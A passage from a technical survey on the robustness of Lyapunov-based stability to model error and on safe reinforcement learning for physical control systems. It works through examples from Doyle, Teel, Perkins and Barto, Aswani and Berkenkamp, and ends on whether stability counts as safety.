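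Whether a model error moves the equilibrium depends on the task. A pendulum balanced upright needs no torque, so its equilibrium is the same even if the model has the wrong mass. An arm held out horizontally needs a torque in proportion to its weight, so if the model has the wrong mass, the arm will sag or rise. The controller can estimate the missing torque as it runs, but Kuntz and Rawlings note that the state then converges only if the unknown quantities stop changing and the estimation errors go to zero.

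One example is a vehicle on a track or a storage tank, modelled as x(t+1) = x(t) + (1 + θ)u(t). The designer assumes θ = 0 and obtains the controller u = −0.6x, clipped to [−1, 1]. The state converges for every θ between −1 and 7/3, so the actuator can be up to 3.3 times as strong as the designer assumed, or weaker by any amount short of complete failure. Above 7/3, the controller overshoots and the state keeps oscillating but stays bounded. Below −1, the actuator works backwards and the state grows without limit. This plant tolerates a weak actuator much better than dx/dt = x + u does, because its state stays constant when u = 0.

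Kuntz and Rawlings also construct a system in which the equilibrium stays at zero and the model error vanishes there, but the state does not converge to zero. The next state is the signed square root of x + (1 + θ)u, where θ is the relative error in the actuator's strength, and the controller is u = −x, clipped. In the model, θ = 0, so any state within 1 of zero reaches zero in one step. With a nonzero θ, the state lands at distance √(|θ||x|) instead. If the actuator is 1% too strong, a state that starts at 0.0001 lands ten times further out, at 0.001, and later steps take it towards 0.01. The square root is infinitely steep at zero, so the error shrinks more slowly than the state, and near zero it outweighs any decrease in V. The damage is small, though, because the state settles no further from zero than |θ|.

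### Input-to-state stability

Eduardo Sontag introduced a general definition of this graceful behaviour in 1989. For a system with disturbance w(t), it requires

‖x(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, t) + γ(sup ‖w‖)

for every start and every bounded disturbance, where sup ‖w‖ is the largest size the disturbance has reached so far. The function β increases with the starting distance and tends to zero over time. The function γ is zero at zero and increases with the disturbance. A system that satisfies the bound for some β and γ is input-to-state stable, or ISS. At first the starting error may dominate, but eventually only γ matters, whatever the start. With no disturbance, the bound reduces to asymptotic stability from every starting state. If the disturbance fades to zero, Rawlings (2025), in *Nonlinear model predictive control*, notes that the state does too.

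The clipped example satisfies such a bound near its equilibrium. If the system starts within 1/2 of zero and the push never exceeds 1/2, the clipping has no effect and |x(t)| ≤ |x(0)|e^(−t) + sup |w|.

Sontag's *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* states that a system is ISS exactly when it has a smooth Lyapunov function V, zero only at the equilibrium and growing without limit away from it, that satisfies dV/dt ≤ −α(‖x‖) + γ(‖w‖). This is the continuous-time form of the perturbation inequality, with the added condition that α grows without limit. The system dx/dt = −arctan x + w shows why that condition is needed. Without a disturbance, x converges to zero from any starting point, but the arctan term never exceeds π/2 in magnitude, so a constant disturbance of w = 2 drives x to infinity.

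Sontag also shows that connecting one ISS system to the input of another gives an ISS system, so engineers can analyse a chain of components one at a time. For example, if the error of a state estimator converges to zero, and the controlled system is ISS with that error as its input, the state converges as well.

For linear systems, asymptotic stability implies ISS. For nonlinear ones it does not, even if the undisturbed system converges exponentially from every starting state. Göksu, in lecture slides on the subject, uses the example

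dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1)w.

Consider the system dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1)w, where w is a disturbance. With w = 0, the state decays to zero from any start. But if x starts at √2 and w(t) = 1/√(2t + 2), the solution is x(t) = √(2t + 2), so the state grows without limit even though the disturbance decays to zero. This happens because the disturbance is multiplied by x² + 1, which grows faster than the stabilizing term −x when x is large. With a constant w of 0.1, a state that starts near zero settles at about 0.1, but one that starts above 9.9 diverges. If w is constant and greater than 0.5, the state diverges from every start.

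Teel and Hespanha found a more extreme system, which *A Remark on an Example By Teel-Hespanha With Applications to Cascaded Systems* (2007) examines in detail. The system converges exponentially from every starting state, yet an arbitrarily small disturbance that itself decays exponentially can drive it to infinity. No Lyapunov function for such a system has a bounded gradient, so no single L in the perturbation inequality is valid everywhere.

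Sontag describes a comparable failure in a simulated robot arm that rotates and extends. A standard controller brings the arm to any fixed target. But some moving targets, even though they stay within bounds, excite a resonance that makes the arm's motion grow without limit.

Real machines usually have limited actuators, and an unstable plant with a limited actuator cannot be input-to-state stable (ISS) for all initial states and disturbances. Rawlings therefore defines robust asymptotic stability as the ISS bound restricted to disturbances up to some size δ and to a set that the state cannot leave under them. Rawlings observes that every control system fails under a large enough disturbance, and gives the tsunami at the Fukushima nuclear plant as an example. A useful control system must at least tolerate small disturbances.

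### Optimal controllers with almost no margin

In one important case, the design method guarantees a reasonable tolerance to model error. For a linear system whose full state can be measured, the controller that minimises a quadratic cost has a phase margin of at least 60 degrees. With a single actuator, the system also stays stable if the actuator has more than half its modelled strength.

Usually the controller has only noisy measurements of part of the state. The optimal design then adds a Kalman filter, which estimates the state by combining the model's prediction with each new measurement. In 1978 John Doyle showed by counterexample that adding the filter leaves no guaranteed stability margin. Kuntz and Rawlings cite his counterexample as a case in which arbitrarily small errors in the gain destabilise the system.

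Doyle's plant has two states,

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂, dx₂/dt = x₂ + u,

and the controller measures only x₁. The designer chooses a weight q, which sets how strongly the cost penalises the state relative to the control effort, and a number s for the assumed intensity of the disturbance relative to the measurement noise. The optimal controller and filter have the gains

p = 2 + √(4 + q), g = 2 + √(4 + s).

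Suppose the true actuator is m times as strong as the designer believed. Stability requires every coefficient of the closed loop's characteristic polynomial to be positive, and two of them depend on m:

p + g − 4 + 2(m − 1)pg and 1 + (1 − m)pg.

With q = s = 60, both gains are 10, so the first expression is positive only for m above 0.92 and the second only for m below 1.01. An actuator 2% stronger than expected therefore destabilises the loop, even though the controller is optimal by its own criterion. Larger values of q and s shrink the stable interval for m towards zero width. Smaller values do not help much, because p and g are always above 4, so a 6.25% increase in actuator strength destabilises the loop for any q and s.

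Each of these closed loops is asymptotically stable under its model and has a smooth Lyapunov function, so each tolerates some model error, but the amount can be arbitrarily small. A designer therefore has to calculate the margin for each design and cannot infer it from optimality.

### A stable controller with no margin at all

Some nonlinear controllers are asymptotically stable under the model but fail under arbitrarily small disturbances. *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (Grimm, Tuna and colleagues, 2004) presents examples from model predictive control. An earlier conference paper, *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (2003), traces the problem to constraints on the state and to short planning horizons combined with a constraint on where the plan must end. *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC* (Allan,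 Bates and colleagues, 2016) reports that Grimm and colleagues found the common version with linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and constraints bounded by flat faces to be robust.

Andrew Teel, who co-wrote both papers, discusses the same phenomenon in *Discrete Time Receding Horizon Optimal Control*. A simple example has two state variables and an input between −1 and 1:

x₁(t+1) = x₁(t)(1 − u(t)), x₂(t+1) = ‖x(t)‖u(t).

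The controller plans two steps ahead and accepts only plans that end exactly at the origin. If x₁ is not zero, the only acceptable plan is u = 1 followed by u = 0. The first action sets x₁ to zero and x₂ to the state's previous distance from the origin, and the second sets x₂ to zero. If x₁ is already zero, the controller applies u = 0 immediately. From any starting state, the system reaches the origin within two steps and never moves further from it, so the closed loop is globally asymptotically stable.

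Now suppose a disturbance adds a tiny δ > 0 to both variables at every step. After the first action, x₁ is δ instead of zero, so the controller discards the rest of its plan and starts again with u = 1. This happens at every step, so the controller never applies u = 0, and the distance from the origin grows by more than δ each time. With δ = 0.001, a state that starts at distance 1 moves beyond distance 2 within a thousand steps. Without the disturbance, it would have reached the origin in two steps. A smaller δ slows the divergence but doesn't prevent it.

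The system has a Lyapunov function, but the perturbation inequality fails because that function has no Lipschitz constant. Let V be ‖x‖² when x₁ = 0 and 2‖x‖² otherwise. Under the model, V falls by exactly ‖x‖² at every step, which is a large drop, but it doubles as soon as x₁ differs from zero. The planned trajectory runs along the line x₁ = 0, and the slightest disturbance pushes the state off it.

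### Continuity and the size of the tolerance

Kellett and Teel (2006), in *On the Robustness of KL-stability for Difference Inclusions*, proved that stability in discrete time is robust exactly when the system has a smooth Lyapunov function, and that a continuous one is enough to prove robustness. Robust here means that for any bounded set of starting states in the region of attraction and any target distance, the eventual error stays within that distance if disturbances stay below some positive level.

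A controller with a discontinuous V may still be robust, because the system may have another V that is continuous. Allan and Rawlings (2018), in *Inherent robustness of discontinuous MPC*, study the system x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + u(t), x₂(t+1) = x₂(t) + u(t)³, which no continuous controller can stabilise. A model predictive controller that plans three steps ahead does stabilise it, but its optimal cost jumps across the curve x₂ = x₁³/9, arbitrarily close to the target. Allan and Rawlings still prove that the controller is robust. Its first action takes the state to a region that meets the curve only at the target, and the gap between the region and the curve grows with distance from the target. A small disturbance therefore cannot push the state across the curve where the jump is large. In Teel's example, by contrast, the first action takes the state directly onto the line where V jumps.

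If the dynamics and the policy are both continuous, an asymptotically stable closed loop always has some robustness to model error. Neural networks with the usual activation functions are continuous, so their policies are too. Policies that switch between several networks or choose from a short list of actions, as many in reinforcement learning do, are generally discontinuous. Asymptotic stability under the model may give these policies no protection against model error.

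Even in the continuous case, the theorem does not give the size of the tolerable error. The engineer has to get it from the Lyapunov function V by checking how much V falls at each step. Suppose V falls by at least 0.01 at every state with b ≤ V(x) ≤ c, and its Lipschitz constant is 5. Then for any error smaller than 0.01/5 = 0.002 per step, every trajectory that starts with V ≤ c ends up in the set V ≤ b + 0.01, provided b + 0.01 < c. Multiplying V by a positive constant does not change the tolerable error, because the fall and the Lipschitz constant grow by the same factor. If a proof establishes only that V falls by some positive amount, the tolerable error could be a billionth, which is too small to protect a real machine.

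The engineer must then show, from physical knowledge or data, that the true error stays below this figure. If it does, starting states with V ≤ c are safe even though the model is wrong, but the state converges to the equilibrium itself only if the error also shrinks fast enough as the state approaches it. If the error can exceed the figure, this Lyapunov function no longer shows that any starting state is safe.

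## Exploring inside the region of attraction, 2002 to 2017

The obvious way to bound a model's error is to run the machine and compare its behavior with the model's predictions. Reinforcement learning also uses these runs to improve the policy, and the algorithm learns most from actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Some of those actions may take the state out of the region of attraction.

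Many algorithms explore by sometimes picking an action at random. In the discrete-time version of the clipped example, x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1(x(t) + u(t)), suppose the state is 0.95 and the algorithm draws u uniformly from between −1 and 1. Any action above −0.45 takes the state past 1, and no later action can bring it back. Nearly three in four random actions therefore make recovery impossible, although the right action would have kept it possible. This does no harm in a simulator, but it may wreck a real machine.

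### Controllers that share a Lyapunov function

Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, removed the dangerous choices before learning began. They developed an idea from *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto, 2000), which had proposed combining reinforcement learning with Lyapunov-based control. The designer builds several controllers that all lower the same function L. The learning algorithm only chooses which controller runs for the next second and never sets the motor torque itself.

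The shared function L is essential because switching between two controllers at the wrong moments can make a system diverge, even if each controller is stable on its own. If both lower the same L, every sequence of switches lowers it too. Perkins and Barto's theorem applies to a target set T and a function L that is positive outside T. If every available choice from every state outside T either leads into T or lowers L by at least a fixed Δ > 0, the system reaches T from a starting state s within L(s)/Δ steps, rounded up. Otherwise, L would fall to zero or below outside T. On the way, L never exceeds its starting value. The theorem holds however the algorithm chooses, including with an untrained policy or random exploration.

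Their main example is a pendulum that hangs at rest and must end upright. The motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the pendulum has to swing back and forth to gather energy. In suitable units its energy is

E = 1 + cos θ + ½(dθ/dt)²,

where θ is the angle from upright. A torque u changes E at the rate u·dθ/dt, and E equals 2 when the pendulum stands still at the top. Perkins and Barto designed two controllers that push in the direction of motion, one with the full torque and one with half of it. (Both use less torque near angles where the push would just balance gravity and the pendulum might stall.) Each raises the energy by at least a fixed amount every second, so L = 2 − E meets the conditions of the theorem. When E reaches 2 the motor switches off and the pendulum coasts to the top.

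This guarantees that the pendulum reaches the upright position, which is weaker than asymptotic stability. With the motor off, the upright position is unstable, and the pendulum approaches it only because its energy is exactly right. Even in simulation, the energy overshot slightly, and Perkins and Barto had to add a small braking torque to remove the excess.

The experiment compared four sets of choices, with 25 runs of 20,000 learning trials each. A test trial without exploration followed each learning trial, and any trial ended if it reached 900 steps.

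| Choices open to the algorithm | First ten tests that reached the goal | Mean time, first ten tests | Mean time, last 1,000 tests | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two energy-raising controllers | 100% | 25.4 s | 21.0 s | 35.2 s |
| the same two and constant torques | 96.0% | 70.7 s | 19.8 s | timed out |
| constant torques only | 82.4% | 222 s | 19.5 s | timed out |
| constant torques and a linear balancing controller | 50.4% | 584 s | 18.7 s | timed out |

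In the second row, the algorithm could use the energy-raising controllers but didn't have to, and some of its test trials never reached the goal. Having the controllers still helped, since fewer early tests failed than with constant torques alone. But Perkins and Barto conclude that good performance at all times requires restricting the algorithm to choices that lower L.

After training, the restricted algorithm took about 12% longer than the least restricted one. The pendulum gains energy slowly when it moves slowly, as it does around each turning point, so the fastest strategy is to brake hard there and turn it round quickly. Braking briefly lowers the energy, which the restriction does not allow.

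Perkins and Barto added a check to existing controllers for a simulated robot arm with three joints. Away from the goal, a controller stays in use as long as it lowers L fast enough, and otherwise a standard controller takes over. The worst test trial had a penalty of 244,510 without the check and 2,412 with it. After training, the average penalty was again slightly worse with the check, at 320 compared with 284 without it.

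Random disturbances weaken the theorem. If each step lowers L only with some probability, the system still reaches T with probability one, but there is no limit on how long that takes. Such a guarantee can be of very little use. In a version of the pendulum task with noise, the noise alone ensures that the pendulum eventually comes near upright under any controller, but in some test trials with constant torques it spent none of the 999 seconds there.

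The larger limitation is that the designer must know the dynamics to prove that L falls. Perkins and Barto concede that someone who knows the dynamics could let the algorithm learn in simulation, where safety during learning doesn't matter. They conjecture that their approach would extend to partly unknown systems if one function served as a Lyapunov function for all the systems the algorithm might face.

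### A safe model and a learned model

Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011), in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, allowed the model to be wrong by a bounded amount. They write the true system as

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + g(x(t), u(t)),

where the designer knows the matrices A and B, and knows of the error g only that it lies in a bounded set W. Their controller keeps two models. The safe model consists of A and B together with every error that W permits. The learned model adds to A and B a correction that a statistical method fits to data while the system runs.

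At each step, the controller searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost according to the learned model. It accepts only sequences that respect the limits on state and action under the safe model, whatever the error is, so the learned model does not affect which sequences are allowed.

To check a plan against every possible error, Aswani and colleagues surround the planned path with a tube that must contain the true path. In the clipped example with a varying push of up to 0.3, the push moves the state by at most 0.03 per step, and the feedback u = −2x shrinks any earlier deviation by a tenth. The tube therefore extends 0.03 to each side after one step, about 0.195 after ten, and never more than 0.3, the ultimate bound found earlier for the same push. The planner tightens the state limits by this distance, so a plan that respects the tighter limits keeps the true state within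 the original ones. The plan must also end in a set that a fixed linear controller can keep forward invariant despite the errors.

Aswani and colleagues prove that if an acceptable plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step, and the state always stays within its limits. The proof drops the first action of the previous plan and adds a final action from the linear controller, and the result is always acceptable. The proof doesn't use the learned model, so the guarantee holds however wrong that model is.

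They call the resulting closed loop stable, but at this point they have proved only that the state stays within bounds. A second theorem shows that the state also approaches its target, up to a small error, if the learned correction is small. So a badly wrong learned model can't push the system past its limits, but it may keep the system away from the target.

They tested the separation directly on a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four propellers. The learning component was a Kalman filter that adjusted the entries of A and B in flight, and they deliberately made it unstable so that it learned the wrong values. The controller still kept the helicopter from hitting the ground. With the filter working properly, the helicopter overshot less than under a controller without learning, and it caught ping-pong balls thrown by a person. The method also controlled the heating and cooling of a single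 room, where it cut energy use by up to 30% on warm days and up to 70% on cooler ones.

They also simulated a jet-engine compressor, where an airflow oscillation called surge can damage the engine. The learning controller reached the operating point faster than one that used only the linear model, and about as fast as one that used the full nonlinear equations. The learning controller took 0.9 seconds to compute each 0.01-second step, though the research software was unoptimised.

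The weak point is that the designer has to fix W in advance. For the compressor, Aswani and colleagues added a safety margin that they describe as subjectively chosen. The guarantee fails if W is too small, but a generous W widens the tubes and makes the controller reject plans that would have been safe. Data never enlarge the set of permitted plans. Aswani and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a controller that relaxed its limits based on the learned model would depend on that model being right.

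### Safety as the ability to recover

Enlarging the safe region from data requires a learned model with a trustworthy error bound. In *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016) used such a model to estimate the region of attraction of a fixed policy from experiments that stay inside it. A year later, Berkenkamp and other co-authors extended the method to a policy that changes as it learns.

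In a talk on the 2016 work, Berkenkamp and colleagues asked why control engineers rarely use learning, and answered "Because safety matters!" Reinforcement learning promises a good policy only in the long run, and the policies it tries on the way may break the machine or hurt someone. Random exploration would almost certainly crash a car. But an algorithm that took only actions with known results would learn nothing. In the 2017 paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues argue that the algorithm must consider whether it can recover from an exploratory action. They define safety "in terms of stability guarantees" because asymptotic stability is exactly this ability to recover.

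Under this definition, an exploratory action must not take the state out of the region of attraction, and a change to the policy must not shrink that region. The definition permits bold actions if the policy can undo their effects.

A conference reviewer of the paper by Berkenkamp and colleagues restated its definition of safety more simply, as never entering a state from which the learner can't return to a low-cost part of the state space. Another reviewer objected that many real systems have forbidden states that a Lyapunov function describes poorly. This is one of several objections to equating safety with stability.

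### Gaussian processes and what the guarantees assume

Both papers split the dynamics into a known prior model and an unknown error g, as Aswani and colleagues do. They estimate g with a Gaussian process, a regression method that returns an error bar with every prediction. It treats the values of g at any finite set of states as jointly Gaussian random variables. A function k(x, x′), the kernel, gives the covariance between the values at x and x′, and so expresses how much a measurement at one state reveals about another. After n measurements y, the prediction at x and its variance are

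μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y, σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k(x).

Here k(x) lists the covariances between x and the measured states, K holds the covariances among the measured states, and s² is the variance of the measurement noise.

With the kernel exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance between two states, σ is 1 everywhere before any data. After one measurement with s² = 0.01, σ is about 0.1 at the measured state, 0.8 at distance 1 and almost 1 at distance 3. The model's uncertainty therefore stays high far from its data, as safe exploration requires.

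In 2017 Berkenkamp and colleagues make four assumptions:

- The dynamics and the policy are Lipschitz continuous, with known constants. In a discontinuous system, a slight change to the policy could alter the behaviour completely, and data from one state would reveal nothing about its neighbours.
- The error bars are calibrated. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state lies within βσ of the predicted one, at all states and actions and after any number of measurements at once.
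- The designer has a Lyapunov function V.
- The designer also has an initial policy that makes the equilibrium asymptotically stable on some small set of states. A policy designed with the prior model will often do, since most models are accurate near the equilibrium.

The method's most important assumption is calibration. For a Gaussian process, calibration follows if the true error g is as smooth as the kernel requires and its norm is at most a known bound B. Data can refute this bound but never confirm it, because g might vary more sharply between the measured states than the bound allows. The designer therefore has to guess how smooth the error is instead of how large it is.

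In the 2016 paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues also assume that g is zero at the equilibrium. This means that the modelling error does not move the equilibrium, a condition that also came up with the weak actuator. They note that without this assumption, one could still hope to prove that the state stays bounded, but not that it converges.

### Testing a whole region from a grid

The 2016 method works in continuous time, where dV/dt depends linearly on g. If g is Gaussian at a state, so is dV/dt, and its error bar can be computed directly. But the method needs measurements of dx/dt, and most sensors record only x. A discrete-time method needs only the states, but V of the next state is a nonlinear function of a Gaussian variable, and its distribution usually has no simple formula.

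The 2017 paper avoids the formula by using the Lipschitz constant L_V of the Lyapunov function. If the next state lies within βσ(x, u) of its prediction μ(x, u), then V at the next state lies in the interval

V(μ(x, u)) ± L_V·β·σ(x, u).

This is the perturbation inequality with βσ in place of the error bound w. The bound now varies from state to state and shrinks where there is new data.

If the upper end of the interval is below V(x) at every state in a sublevel set, the set lies in the region of attraction. A computer can test only finitely many states, so Berkenkamp and colleagues lay a grid over the state space such that every state is within τ of some grid point. Between a state and its grid point, the change in V over one step can differ by at most Lτ, where

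L = L_V·L_f·(L_π + 1) + L_V,

and L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy. The first term covers the difference in V at the next state, which arises from the difference in state and the resulting difference in action. The second covers the difference in V at the current state. It is enough, then, to check at each grid point x that

upper end of the interval < V(x) − Lτ.

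Theorem 2 of the paper states that if every grid point in a sublevel set passes this stricter test, then with probability at least 1 − δ, V falls at every state in the set, and the set is a region of attraction.

For the clipped example in discrete time with V = |x|, the constants are L_V = 1, L_f = 1.1 and L_π = 2, so L is 4.3. With τ = 0.001, V has to fall by more than 0.0043 at each grid point, plus whatever the model uncertainty adds:

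| Uncertainty βσ in the next state | States that pass the test |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | none |
| 0.04 | 0.443 < \|x\| < 0.557 |
| 0.02 | 0.243 < \|x\| < 0.757 |
| 0.01 | 0.143 < \|x\| < 0.857 |
| 0 | 0.043 < \|x\| < 0.957 |

As data reduce the uncertainty, the outer edge moves towards the true limit of 1. Even with a perfect model, the edge stops at 0.957 because of the grid.

States near zero fail the test in every row because V barely falls there. No grid is fine enough for the test to pass all the way to the equilibrium, so the initial policy must already be known to work in the remaining region. With an uncertainty of 0.02, for example, that region extends up to 0.243. For their pendulum, Berkenkamp and colleagues eased this requirement with a kernel that makes the possible model error shrink to zero towards the equilibrium, which is allowed because g is assumed to be zero there.

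### The learning loop

The 2017 algorithm repeats four steps.

1. It updates the policy to lower the predicted cost, with a penalty wherever V might not fall by enough.
2. It finds the largest c for which every grid point with V(x) ≤ c passes the stricter test. This sublevel set is the certified region.
3. Among the pairs of state and action that surely lead back into the certified region, it selects the one with the widest interval for V.
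4. It drives the system to that state, applies the action, records the next state and refits the Gaussian process.

The third step allows more than Perkins and Barto do, because an exploratory action need not lower V. It only has to keep the state inside the certified region, from which the policy can bring it back. Suppose that in the clipped example the certified region is |x| ≤ 0.9. From 0.5, every action between −1 and 1 leads to a state below 0.66, so the algorithm can try any of them. From 0.89, near the edge, it needs an action below −0.79 to keep the next state under 0.9. If the next state is also uncertain by 0.02, the action must be below −0.99, which leaves almost no room to explore.

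If an update makes the policy worse and the certified region shrinks, the algorithm can return to the previous policy. It can also use that policy as a backup whenever the state gets close to the edge of the region while the system travels to the next measurement.

By Theorem 3, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the certified region lies inside the current policy's true region of attraction after every round. This probability applies to all rounds together, so the risk doesn't add up from round to round.

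Berkenkamp and colleagues prove their exploration guarantee, Theorem 4, for an idealised version of the algorithm that finds the best possible policy in each round and uses the Lipschitz constants to extend its safe set cautiously from grid point to grid point. With joint probability at least 1 − δ, the certified region is always truly safe, no exploratory action leaves the true region of attraction, and after finitely many measurements the algorithm has explored at least as much as a reference algorithm given V at the next state to within ε. It never declares anything safe that a reference algorithm with perfect information would not. Both reference algorithms start from the same initial set and use the same V, so "full exploration" means the largest region that this V can certify, and a poor choice of V limits that region permanently.

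The number of measurements is finite but may be very large. In the 2016 version of the theorem, for a fixed policy, it grows at least in proportion to the number of grid points in the safe set and to 1/ε².

### The pendulum experiments

The 2016 experiment simulates a pendulum of 0.15 kg and half a metre, balanced upright by a motor that cannot recover it from more than 30 degrees. The designer's model is linear, has no friction and puts the mass at 0.1 kg. A lighter pendulum is easier to hold, and in the model the same motor could hold it at up to about 43 degrees. Berkenkamp and colleagues accordingly found that the region of attraction computed from the designer's model was too large and included states from which the simulated pendulum falls.

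Their algorithm started from a set of states within 5 degrees of upright and moving at no more than 10 degrees per second. After 100 measurements, the certified region was much larger than this set and lay inside the true region of attraction. The certified region was still smaller than the true one, mainly because of the margin Lτ, which a finer grid would reduce.

In 2017 Berkenkamp and colleagues repeated the task with the small neural-network policy described earlier. The prior model again had too low a mass and no friction. The initial policy, optimal for that model, pushed the real pendulum too weakly and stabilized it only in a small region. For V they used the policy's estimated long-run cost, which reinforcement learning already computes and which can serve as a Lyapunov function under suitable conditions. After 50 data points, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial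 one and still lay inside the true region of attraction. The pendulum never fell during learning, and the learned policy brought it upright far better than the initial policy had.

### Where practice was weaker than the theorems

Neither experiment used the confidence factor that the theory requires. In the 2016 paper, the factor is the square root of

β = 2B + 300γ·log³(n/δ),

where γ measures how much n measurements can reveal about g. With n = 100 and δ = 0.05, and even if B were 0 and γ only 1, the factor would be about 360. Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2. With the theoretical value the intervals would have been so wide that the certified region could hardly have grown.

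A factor of 2 gives about 95% confidence at each individual state, and only if the Gaussian process describes the error correctly. The theorems need the bound to hold at all states at once, which is a much stronger claim. In 2017 Berkenkamp and colleagues also fixed the factor at 2 and acknowledged that it covers states only individually. The certified regions turned out to be correct, which is good evidence for this pendulum and this kernel, but the stated probability of 1 − δ no longer applies.

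The practical algorithm also lacks the exploration guarantee. Finding the policy with the largest certifiable region is intractable, so the 2017 algorithm improves the policy by gradient descent and then certifies the resulting region. It may get stuck with a small region, which reduces performance but doesn't make the certificate wrong.

The theory assumes that the system can reach any state in the certified region. A reviewer of Berkenkamp and colleagues' work pointed out that a reinforcement-learning algorithm can't just sample a state, since it may have to plan over many steps to reach it. The 2016 experiment did not face this difficulty because its published code, *inverted pendulum*, evaluates the true equations at the selected state and passes the result to the Gaussian process without simulating how the system gets there. The experiment therefore tests whether the algorithm selects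 safe states, but not whether a machine could move between them safely.

### Why grids fail in high dimension

The 2016 pendulum has two state variables. *inverted pendulum* uses 500 grid values for each, or 250,000 points in total, and notes that 100 rounds of learning may take about a minute on a laptop. A pendulum on a cart has four state variables. With 500 values for each, the grid would have 62.5 billion points, and 100 rounds would take nearly six months at the same speed per point. A quadrotor has twelve state variables, which would give about 2 × 10³² points.

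A coarser grid does not solve this problem, because the margin Lτ grows with the spacing. In the clipped example, V never falls by more than 0.05 in a step, so with L = 4.3 no state passes once τ exceeds 0.0116, even if the model is perfect. Neural-network policies tend to make the problem worse, because software usually bounds a network's Lipschitz constant by multiplying bounds for its layers, and the product can be far above the true value. If such a bound were 20 instead of 2 in the example, L would rise to 24.1, and τ would have to be below about 0.002.

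Berkenkamp and colleagues reply that the algorithm doesn't have to certify policies in real time, since any certified policy remains safe while the next calculation runs. One of their reviewers answered that the running time could still be exponential in the dimension, and asked them to acknowledge the difficulty openly. Working offline might make a six-month calculation tolerable, but not one that has to check 10³² points. One suggestion, in the 2016 code, is to test only states near the boundary of the certified region. Another, in the 2017 paper, is to use a grid that is fine only where it needs to be. Both save a great deal of work in two dimensions. But the boundary of a twelve-dimensional region has eleven dimensions, and at the same spacing it would still need something like 10²⁹ points.

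## Whether stability counts as safety

Berkenkamp and colleagues call a state safe if the policy can bring the system from that state back to the equilibrium. In much of the literature on verification and control, by contrast, a system is safe if it never does certain forbidden things, whether or not it reaches its goal.

### Safety and liveness

This other meaning comes from computer science, from work on proving that programs running side by side behave correctly. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) distinguished safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. For example, a safety property might state that a program never puts a message into a full buffer, and a liveness property might state that the program eventually finishes.

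In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) formalized the distinction between safety and liveness, treating a property as a set of infinite sequences of states. Every violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable moment, and no continuation can repair it. With a liveness property, any finite sequence can be continued in a way that satisfies the property. They proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

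Asymptotic stability divides in the same way, into stability and convergence. For a fixed tolerance ε, stability requires the state to always stay within ε of the equilibrium. If the state leaves, it does so at a definite time, and returning later does not undo the violation, so Tan and Platzer call stability a safety property. Convergence is a liveness property because a trajectory that is still far from the equilibrium after an hour could converge later.

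Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, identify safety with forward invariance and give asymptotic stability as an example of liveness, and on that basis argue that control theory has neglected safety. But their classification considers only the convergence half of asymptotic stability, and it depends on how the requirement is worded. The bound that defines exponential stability implies convergence, yet with its constants fixed in advance it is purely a safety property, because any violation can be identified at a particular time.

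Alpern and Schneider's definition also allows continuations that a real machine could not follow. In the clipped example, dx/dt = x + u with u between −1 and 1, once x exceeds 1, it can never come back. For this machine, crossing 1 is irreparable and happens at an identifiable moment, so staying inside the region of attraction is a safety requirement in the computer scientists' sense too. The two sides still disagree about whether a safe system must also converge, and about forbidden states from which the system could recover.

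### Each property without the other

Suppose a robot's hand moves along a line towards a target at x = 0, following dx/dt = −x, with distances in metres and time in seconds. It starts at x = 1, and a person is standing between x = 0.4 and x = 0.6. The closed loop is exponentially stable and V = x² decreases throughout, but the hand reaches the person after about half a second. Asymptotic stability does not rule this out, because the person is not part of the system's state.

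A controller can be safe without reaching its goal. A parked car, for example, stays in its lane and within the speed limit but never reaches its destination. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, calls a system passively safe if it stays within its allowed set when the controller does nothing. A robot whose controller sets its velocity directly is passively safe around fixed obstacles, because it stays still when the controller does nothing. Kim warns that successful demonstrations on such robots are poor evidence for a method meant for machines with inertia.

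The clipped system cannot stop this way, because with u = 0 its state drifts away from zero. A controller that only keeps |x| below 0.9 must therefore still push the state back when it nears that limit. For unstable machines such as the X-29, this means that avoiding disaster requires much of the same control action as recovery.

### One set that gives both

If a Lyapunov function decreases along trajectories throughout a sublevel set, and that set lies entirely inside the allowed states, the function guarantees both stability and safety for every start in the set. In the robot-hand example, V = x² gives this guarantee for starts less than 0.4 from the target, but not for a start at 1, on the far side of the person.

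*Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026) applies this idea to reinforcement learning. The learning algorithm chooses feedback gains only from a family that keeps the error dynamics stable, and a sublevel set keeps the state within its limits whichever gains the algorithm chooses.

The drawback is that the sublevel set may be much smaller than the set of allowed states. If the limits form a box and V is quadratic, the sublevel sets are ellipsoids, and the largest one that fits fills 79% of the box in two dimensions, 31% in four and 0.03% in twelve. These figures somewhat overstate the practical loss, because most of a high-dimensional box lies near its corners, where many variables are close to their limits at once. Other shapes of V can fill more of the box. But Ames and colleagues object that any Lyapunov function also makes every smaller sublevel set invariant, which safety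 does not require.

No choice of V helps if recovery is impossible from some of the allowed states. *Computing Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that it may be impossible to stay inside the allowed set and converge from every state in it unless the set lies within the null controllable region and some admissible control can keep the state inside the set.

### Control barrier functions

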